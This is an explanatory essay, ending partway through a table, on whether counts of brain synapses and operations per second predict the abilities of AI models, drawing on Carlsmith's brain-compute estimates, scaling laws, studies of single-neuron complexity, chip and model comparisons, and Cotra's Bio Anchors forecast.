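# Do storage and compute comparisons between brains and AI models predict capability?

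## What is counted when a brain is compared with an AI model

Comparisons between the human brain and AI models usually start with a count. One common method compares the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells, with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Another compares the estimated number of operations a brain performs each second with the number a computer performs. People then use the ratio to predict the model's ability. They expect a model with a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses to fall far short of a person, and a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses to come close.

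Engineers and mathematicians still use counts to compare brains with AI models. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a proposal to build neural networks directly into hardware, makes a "biology counting argument": because the brain has far more than a trillion synapses, and its cells behave in more complex ways than artificial neurons, human-level intelligence may require models with 10^15 parameters, or perhaps 10^18 or even 10^21. The top of that range is a million times the bottom, so the count alone does little to establish how large a model would need to be. In *Hostages*, Mordecki (2026) asks whether machines can replace mathematicians and begins by comparing synapse counts with parameter counts, and the number of words a person meets by adulthood with the number in a model's training text. Mordecki fairly calls these comparisons crude, but they are the ones most people make.

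### Neurons, synapses, parameters and tokens

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, describes how neurons usually signal to each other. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical spike down a long fibre to its synapses, the places where it meets other neurons. There the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The expected size of this effect is the synapse's weight, which changes with past activity on both sides of the gap. These changes are one way a brain learns.

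Artificial neural networks began as a simplification of this picture. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices can do simple calculations. A unit in a modern network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. These weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters.

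A synapse and a parameter each set how strongly one unit acts on another, but the similarity is loose. A parameter is a single number that, in ordinary use, stays fixed once training ends, while a synapse's strength changes over several timescales. Neurons also influence each other through diffusing chemicals and direct electrical junctions, which a count of ordinary synapses leaves out.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained the models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* on web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable.

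### Totals and rates, training and running

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for real numbers. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP/s, the number performed per second, measures its speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Rates and totals are easy to confuse because estimates for brains are normally rates, while the figure for training a model is a total. Comparing them requires choosing a period over which to add up the brain's computation, and a brain's total over twenty years is about 175,000 times its total over an hour. Brains also do no floating-point arithmetic, so, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, any FLOP/s figure for a brain involves a translation.

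The arithmetic is simpler for models. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute, bringing the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training compute is therefore roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues set out this accounting, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test suite for methods of predicting model performance, still uses the factor of 6.

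Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Running it takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so one copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs only 10^12 FLOP/s. The compute used in training is enough to generate 600 billion tokens. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about 10^19 FLOP to train and uses about 10^10 to label one picture, a billionth as much. A computer fast enough to run a capable model may therefore be far too slow to train one.

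Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, note that this design allows a large model to use relatively little compute. For such a model, the rules for estimating compute apply only to the active parameters, the ones a given token passes through. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, needs about 10^11 FLOP per token, a twentieth of what the full count would suggest. It therefore needs more storage than an ordinary model with 200 billion parameters but less compute per token.

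The rule of 2 also leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to earlier text in the model's context window, which is the text it can process at one time. This omission hardly matters for short texts, but by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the uncounted computation equals the counted computation in a standard model with an internal width of 8,192 numbers once the context reaches about 98,000 tokens.

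Operations are only one of the resources a computer needs. Carlsmith's estimates assume that it also has enough memory, and enough bandwidth to move data to the processors, without which even fast processors would sit idle.

### State space and knowledge

Counts of synapses and parameters also serve as measures of storage. A system's storage capacity depends on the size of its state space, the set of distinguishable configurations it can be in. Suppose a model has three parameters of 4 bits each. Each parameter has 2^4 = 16 possible settings. The parameters can be set independently, so the model has 16 × 16 × 16 = 2^12 = 4,096 configurations. The base-2 logarithm of that number, 12, is the capacity in bits.

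A system's total number of bits is the sum of the bits in its parts, but its number of possible configurations is the product of the number of settings each part has. The two have been confused in published estimates. *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* (2015) gives a number of possible brain states only about five times as large as its number of bits, which is the figure one gets by adding up the settings of the individual synapses. The same method would give the tiny model 48 states (16 + 16 + 16) instead of 4,096.

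Even a correct capacity figure is a poor guide to knowledge. A hard disk filled with random digits has exactly the same state space as an identical disk filled with an encyclopedia. Capacity limits how much a system could hold, but it doesn't measure whether the contents are about anything, or whether the system can find and use them. For example, a neural network's parameters start out as random numbers, so at the start of training a model already has all the parameters it will ever have but knows nothing. This came up when readers of the essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argued over one of its puzzles, which was why language models remember so many more facts than a person with so many fewer connections.

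### Loss and the scaling law

To see what training adds, researchers measure loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, they take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token and reverse the sign. The loss is the average of these values over the whole text, in units called nats. Kaplan and colleagues' models chose among 50,257 possible tokens. A model that gave them all equal probability would score about 10.8, and a new network with random parameters does little better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent on the right token.

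Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with a short formula, a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since no one can foresee every next word of a text. A/N^α is the loss added because the model has a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added because it has seen a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast each shrinks as N or D grows. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the fitted values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, the law gives the following results.

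| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 2.05 |
| 10 billion | 760 billion | 4.6 × 10^22 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 2.05 |
| 10 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.00 |

Neither the parameter count nor the compute determines the loss on its own. Three of these models have 10 billion parameters, but each has a different loss. The two trained with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP also have different losses. A model trained on only 200 billion tokens would not get below a loss of about 1.97, however many parameters it had.

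Researchers still use this formula. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits it and notes that doing so requires good training runs across a wider range of model sizes and data amounts than fitting a simple curve of loss against compute. Such a curve can predict loss somewhat beyond the range of the models used to fit it. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) extended one to a training run with ten times more compute than any in the fit, predicting a loss of 2.74 nats when the measured loss was 2.76.

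That success does not carry over to brains. The constants come from networks of one broad type learning from text, and Kaplan and colleagues caution that some of their own constants depend on how the text is cut into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. There is no reason to believe the number produced by substituting a synapse count for N. Loss also measures only prediction, so researchers have to test skill at a task separately.

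The table also shows a difference in data efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The models in its two middle rows reach the same loss, but the larger one uses 200 billion tokens and the smaller one 760 billion. The larger model is therefore almost four times as data-efficient, though it uses more than twice the compute. *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on the brain as a physical machine, likewise lists data efficiency separately from efficiency in energy, space, speed and circuitry. *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, by guicost, compares honeybees with image classifiers and found that the bees needed far fewer examples, while the classifiers seemed to need less compute.

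### Three claims that rest on the same numbers

Some comparisons use the brain only as a unit of measurement. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) expresses the computing power of civilisations in "brain-equivalents" but denies that a computer as fast as a brain would reproduce a mind. Most writers go further and use the numbers to judge whether the hardware is good enough, which systems are more capable, or when machines will match people. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

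The sufficiency claim is that a computer with the brain's operations per second is powerful enough to do what the brain does. Carlsmith adds the condition "given the right software, which may be very hard to create", and counts trained models as software. A machine that matched people across the full range of cognitive tasks at or below the estimated operations per second would confirm the claim, but a machine that failed at that speed would not refute it, because the software might be at fault. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how hard the software can be to create. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. Evidence against sufficiency would have to come mainly from neuroscience, for instance a demonstration that human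 abilities depend on processes inside the cell that the estimate left out and that take far more computation.

If a machine matched people using much less compute than the brain is estimated to use, the estimate would still be sufficient, only higher than needed. But it would no longer be plausible that the brain's count is necessary, which the biology counting argument relies on. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is strictly required.

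The ranking claim is that systems with higher counts are more able. *GPT-175bee* expresses this as a joke by measuring models in bees, with one bee equal to a billion parameters. guicost uses the idea to predict that models which use about as much compute as a bee's brain should perform about as well as bees. To test the claim, one can rank a set of systems by count and by score on the same tasks, then check whether the two rankings agree. A few exceptions would weaken the claim only slightly, but if smaller systems regularly beat larger ones, it fails, at least for those tasks. The claim might also hold within one family of systems but not between families.

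Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, described a well-known exception to ranking by number of connections in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). He said the biggest chatbots had about a hundredth of the brain's connections but knew far more than any person, which suggested "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". This is strong evidence against such a ranking for one ability, the recall of facts. It is weaker evidence about learning methods, because the chatbots had also read vastly more than any person, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the reading.

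The dating claim is that human-level AI will arrive at about the time when machines reach the brain's count. Carlsmith cites classic forecasts by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil that emphasise this moment, though both recognised that software was a further problem and addressed it separately. A sufficient rate of operations is not enough to predict a date, because the system also has to be trained. The forecaster must estimate how much compute and data training will require, how quickly better methods will reduce these requirements, and what computing will cost. Human-level performance that appeared soon after hardware passed the predicted threshold, and not before, would support the claim. Human-level performance from machines far below the threshold would count against it, as would many years of adequate hardware without such performance. A forecast can also get the year right because two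 of its errors cancel, so a fair test has to check the inputs as well as the date.

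## Estimates of the brain's computing power, set against today's hardware

The sufficiency claim needs a figure for the brain's operations per second, but nobody can measure one directly. Neuroscientists can't record all the signals that enter a neuron in a living brain, and they don't know what task most of the brain's circuits perform. Published estimates therefore vary widely. Among those Carlsmith collected, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's alone range from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a coarse model of populations of neurons, to 10^43, for a simulation of the random behaviour of single molecules. The figure depends mostly on how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to copy.

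Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score on the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for American students. He compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one across the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. He is a philosopher by training, so he consulted more than 30 experts, and he used four methods to make his estimate.

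### Counting spikes at synapses

He gives most weight to the "mechanistic method", which adds up the computation needed to model the signals that brain cells send each other. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals that leave the cell, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry.

The main calculation starts with the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons, which have 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. An average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so synapses receive a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike received, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

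Carlsmith's firing rate is lower than the one many earlier authors used. In 1999, for instance, Ray Kurzweil assumed that each of 10^14 connections performs 200 calculations a second, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. Carlsmith prefers the low rate mainly because spikes use energy. He cites Peter Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

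The allowance of 1 FLOP covers the simplest account of a synapse, in which an arriving spike adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the next neuron. The allowance of 100 FLOP leaves room for complications, such as the rise and fall of the current through a synapse over several milliseconds, for which the researcher Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP. The two ends of Carlsmith's range differ by a factor of 10,000. This allowance accounts for a factor of 100, and the synapse count and the firing rate account for a factor of 10 each.

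The estimate must also include the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. An integrate-and-fire model, which adds up inputs until they cross a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The more realistic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the currents through the cell's membrane, takes about a million. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow, but he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. Other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, are mostly slower or less precise than spikes, and he expects them to add little to the total even where they matter to the task.

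The result depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse's computation counts only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, which means 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second if each step is a millisecond. That is at least a thousand times the number of spike arrivals for the same brain activity.

### Scaling up from the eye, and down from the energy supply

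The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. It grew out of an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who began with the retina, the neural tissue in the eye that carries out the first stage of vision. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, judged that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations a second, and scaled the figure up to 10^14 for the whole brain.

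Carlsmith (2020) points out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that the retina does considerably more, such as anticipating motion, adapting to different lighting and signalling that an expected stimulus is missing. Artificial networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though these networks may use far more computation than the task requires. Scaling up from the retina to the brain is just as uncertain, because the brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times as large, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

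Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient image classifier of the time, used about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle estimate supposes that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times more, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that this work occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He acknowledges that the inputs are "very made-up", but they would have to be very wrong to push the result far above 10^17.

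The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer with the same power supply could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. With 8-bit arithmetic the ceiling falls to about 10^21, and with the circuits that computers now use for multiplication, to about 10^19. The argument has a gap, because in theory a system can compute while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still doubts that the brain needs more FLOP/s than the limit method allows, in part because several experts were confident that it does much less computing than its energy would permit.

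The communication method compares how much information the brain moves around with how much a computer does. Carlsmith examined it only briefly, and it has produced two quite different estimates.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, retina | Moravec's 10^9 calculations per second | 10^12 to 10^15 |
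| Functional, retina | Networks that predict retinal firing | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional, visual cortex | An image classifier at ten pictures a second | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | A power supply of 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Comparison with one graphics chip | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. The first figure is closer to the middle of his range of uncertainty than to a measurement, though people often quote it as one. His conclusion leaves room for a nearly 50 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^15. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards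 low numbers.

### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

Computers can be compared with brains on measures other than arithmetic speed. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015), written for the research group AI Impacts, uses traversed edges per second, or TEPS. In the standard test, a computer builds a large network of points and links in its memory, then searches through it. The score is the number of links it follows each second. Large computers often do badly at this because their processors wait for data to arrive.

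The traversed edges per second (TEPS) benchmark can't be run on a brain, so Grace counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain's estimated score is 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The Sequoia supercomputer, which held the record at the time, scored 0.23 × 10^14. By this measure, the brain was between about 0.8 and 28 times as fast as Sequoia.

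This is almost the same count that the mechanistic method starts with. The two estimates diverge only at the next step, which converts spikes into FLOP. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP for every link they can follow, and applied that ratio to the brain to get the last row of the table.

The choice can reverse the ranking of brain and machine. At the same ratio, Sequoia's score corresponds to about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, thirteen times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. So Sequoia had either thirteen times the brain's computing power or as little as 1/28 of it. Both figures are valid, but there is no single ratio between brain and machine, because supercomputers have a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to communication and the brain seems to have the opposite balance.

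### How much does one neuron compute?

The mechanistic range assumes that a neuron is a fairly simple device. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested this by finding how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, and recorded, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and when the neuron fired. Then they trained artificial networks to predict that record from the same input.

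A network with a single hidden unit was enough for an integrate-and-fire neuron, while the simulated rat neuron took seven layers of 128 units each. The version published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, a page from ELSC, the brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem where the three work, gives the network's size as 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons.

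Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that let current through depending on the voltage around them. They make the effect of one synapse depend on the activity of neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer predicted the neuron's behaviour equally well.

Carlsmith extended the seven-layer network's computation to the whole brain. The network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total would be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is 20,000 times the top of his mechanistic range, and he gave less than a 10 percent chance to the region it falls in.

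Beniaguev and colleagues described their measure as an upper bound, since their training might have missed a much smaller network, and released their data so that others could look for one. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues found one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). Their model keeps a set of internal values that fade slowly, roughly as the charge on a neuron's membrane does, so it doesn't have to re-examine the recent past at every step. It met the same standard of accuracy with about 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million for the earlier network. A variant that first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as the branches of a real neuron might, needed 8,000.

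If each of those 8,000 parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the brain's total falls from 2 × 10^21 to about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The neuron being modeled is the same, but the size of the model depends heavily on how well its design suits the neuron, and further searching could find a smaller one. The new total is still sixteen times the top of the mechanistic range. If a computer must reproduce every neuron's spikes to the millisecond, it would probably need more than 10^15 FLOP/s.

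#### Human neurons and rat neurons

In July 2026 the same laboratory published a comparison of human and rat neurons in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The university's announcement, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), presents it as evidence that human intelligence depends partly on the power of individual cells and not only on their number. If so, a human synapse or neuron would have more computing power than a rat's, and counts alone would understate the difference between the species.

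*What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, an earlier draft by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, explains the method. They simulated 12 human and 12 rat neurons and trained a three-layer network of the same size to imitate each one. They scored a neuron's complexity by how poorly the network imitated it, with 0 for a nearly perfect imitation and 1 for a very poor one. Human neurons averaged 0.38 and rat neurons 0.22.

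Human neurons have larger trees of dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, and the total area of the tree predicted the index better than any other feature of a neuron's shape. Human neurons also have more NMDA receptors, which respond more sharply to voltage. When the researchers gave all 24 neurons rat-type synapses, the human ones still scored higher, but the gap narrowed.

The index magnifies a small difference between human and rat neurons. It is calculated from a standard prediction score, the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above a randomly chosen millisecond without one. The average index values correspond to scores of about 0.994 for human neurons and 0.997 for rat neurons. The researchers' data page on Hugging Face, *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists every network, and all of them scored above 0.99. On average, for each real spike, the networks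 wrongly gave a higher rating to about six of every thousand quiet milliseconds in human neurons and about three in rat neurons.

The ranking seems robust. Aizenbud and colleagues found much the same order when they used networks of other depths, and *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review, describes a human neuron that was harder to imitate than its rat counterpart at every depth. The link to intelligence is much weaker. Aizenbud and colleagues did not measure what people or rats can do, and rats were the only other mammal in the comparison, although the announcement refers to "other mammals". The index also does not convert into FLOP/s, because they used a network of the same size for every neuron.

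#### Biology that may do no useful computing

A neuron can be hard to predict without doing much that is useful. Carlsmith remarks that it can take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but this doesn't mean a hurricane can do what a supercomputer does. The same objection applies to measuring a neuron's power by the size of the network that imitates it. ELSC says future work will have to determine which of these capabilities the brain uses.

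In some circuits, much of the detail seems not to matter. About 30 neurons in the stomach of a crab or lobster produce rhythms that drive its muscles. Researchers who simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties gave nearly the same rhythm. A computer could therefore produce the rhythm without copying any one set of values. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological mechanisms help it change smoothly from one mode of operation to another, and that most computer models can't do this. Detail that seems redundant for one task may therefore be useful for another.

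Another argument for low estimates, which Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, is that a neuron's branches add only a limited amount of computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold-like operation that takes 10 FLOP to the sum, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which applies its own operation before passing its result to the cell body, the neuron can do more interesting things, but the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more of these operations than there are inputs, which limits the extra computation.

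Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in the argument. His main estimate counts computation only for spikes, which are rare. If the branches need updating every millisecond whether or not a spike arrives, a hundred or a thousand of them per neuron could raise the total by a similar factor.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates, but Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that the experiment would work. For now the low estimates seem more likely to be right for most tasks, because the high ones are based on imitations of neurons that have already turned out to be over a thousand times larger than necessary. But the case for the low estimates rests mostly on a lack of evidence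 that the detail in neurons matters, and such evidence is very hard to collect.

### The estimate against a current chip and a current model

When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia rates its newer B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. One B200 therefore has more than twice the computing power that he thought was probably enough to match a human brain. Reaching the top of the mechanistic range would take about 45 B200s, and reaching 10^21 FLOP/s would take about 440,000.

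The comparison looks different for memory. If each synapse took one byte, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A B200 holds about 180 gigabytes, so storing them would take roughly 550 to 5,500 chips. People who simulate brains have long had this problem. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich's simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes for its synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step instead of storing it.

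Bandwidth is a further obstacle. With 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving every second, a computer that fetched one byte for each would have to move 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second, and the B200 moves about 8. Its processors could do the arithmetic for a simple model of a brain, but bandwidth would limit their speed even at the bottom of the range, which is consistent with the estimate in TEPS.

All of this assumes that the computer imitates the brain synapse by synapse. An AI model can do the brain's tasks differently, and we can calculate how much computing power it uses from the published figures for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and announced a speed of 60 tokens a second. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one copy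 running at that speed uses about 4.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

That is less than half the low end of the mechanistic range, about a 225th of 10^15, and about 0.2 percent of the arithmetic a single B200 can do. But at one byte per parameter the model fills 671 gigabytes, nearly the memory of four B200s, and it must read about 37 gigabytes of active parameters to write one token. At 60 tokens a second, that is 2.2 terabytes a second, over a quarter of one chip's bandwidth. A single conversation therefore reaches the limits of memory and bandwidth long before the limit of arithmetic, and companies serve many users at once largely so that each read of the parameters produces more tokens.

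This gives the sufficiency claim some support. Language models now write substantial software and solve Putnam problems, two kinds of task that Carlsmith chose in 2020 to illustrate what a brain can do. Some of the best results came from many copies working at once, but it would take 225 simultaneous copies of a model like V3 to use 10^15 FLOP/s. For tasks like these, the brain's estimated computing power looks like more than enough, and it is hard to see how it could be necessary.

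While a person solves a mathematics problem, the brain is also processing vision, controlling the body and forming lasting memories. If the work that a language model does took up 1 percent of the brain, scaling V3 up in the way Moravec scaled up the retina would give 4.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. If it took up 0.1 percent, the result would be 4.4 × 10^15. Both figures are close to Carlsmith's, but this agreement is only weak support because nobody knows the right percentage and V3 isn't as good as a person at everything it does.

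### What parity did not bring

Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts can now be checked. Moravec argued that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI", so ability would follow hardware fairly closely. In 1998 he expected cheap machines to have the brain's computing power in the 2020s. The V100 came close to meeting that forecast, providing about 10^14 FLOP/s for $10,000 in 2020. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach his figure of 2 × 10^16 by about 2020. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10^13, so his forecast was too high by a factor of roughly 2,000.

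Hardware prices allow a sharper test. Grace asked when a computer with the brain's power would cost $100 an hour, about what a well-paid person costs. Moravec's estimate of the brain's power put this before 2015, Kurzweil's around 2019, and her own, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), between about 2022 and 2029. If hardware were all that mattered, she noted, human-level AI should then be replacing well-paid people. Moravec's estimate therefore implies that this should have been happening before 2015, but no AI system at that time could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject.

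The delay is even longer if supercomputers are counted. In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner became the first machine to sustain 10^15 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about 4 × 10^17 in 2020, or 400 times Carlsmith's central estimate, but no existing program could have made it think like a person. V3 would have run on either machine with most of the computing capacity unused, but nobody knew what values its 671 billion parameters should have.

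Carlsmith wrote that even if his best guesses were right, they did not imply that AI as capable as the brain would arrive soon, because somebody would still have to create and train it. To show how much practice training can take, he gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

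## The Bio Anchors forecast: from brain compute to a date

The best-known attempt to forecast a date from the brain's operations per second is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, started from Carlsmith's figure for the brain and asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She had in mind a model that could raise the growth rate of the world economy from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent.

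Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she used six biological reference points, or anchors, and gave each a probability. She then projected how fast better methods would reduce the requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. The forecast date is the first year in which developers could afford the required compute. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the method treats compute as the key bottleneck.

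### From brain speed to training compute

Cotra gave 65 percent of the probability to three anchors based on a neural network with roughly the brain's computing power. She assumed artificial networks would be somewhat less efficient than brains, so she raised Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s to 10^16. Her unit was FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.

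She then needed a parameter count. Typical networks performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and she reckoned that a model working at human speed would make between 0.1 and 10 passes a second. The result was a range from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, centred on 3 × 10^14, which is close to the number of synapses in a brain. Training compute follows from a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

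F is the number of FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of examples the model has to learn from, which Cotra extrapolated from existing models. H is the effective horizon length, the average number of subjective seconds the model must work before it gets useful feedback on one example.

Suppose a model has to learn to pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person, and each attempt takes an hour of play. Cotra guessed that this would need a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives about 65 billion attempts of 3,600 seconds each, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. If the same network got feedback every second, training it would take 1/3,600 as much compute.

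The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A language model gets feedback on every token it predicts, so its horizon can be very short. But she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that standard training algorithms learn far too slowly for this. Training might have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning. Evolution shaped the human ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years, and it might take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

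Developers might avoid such long horizons by breaking a long task into short ones. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's plain-language account of the method, gives the example of a model that practises writing the next sentence of an essay. The model may then be able to write a whole essay one sentence at a time, without having trained on whole essays. Cotra therefore spread her estimate over short, medium and long horizons.

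| Anchor | What it is based on | Median training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
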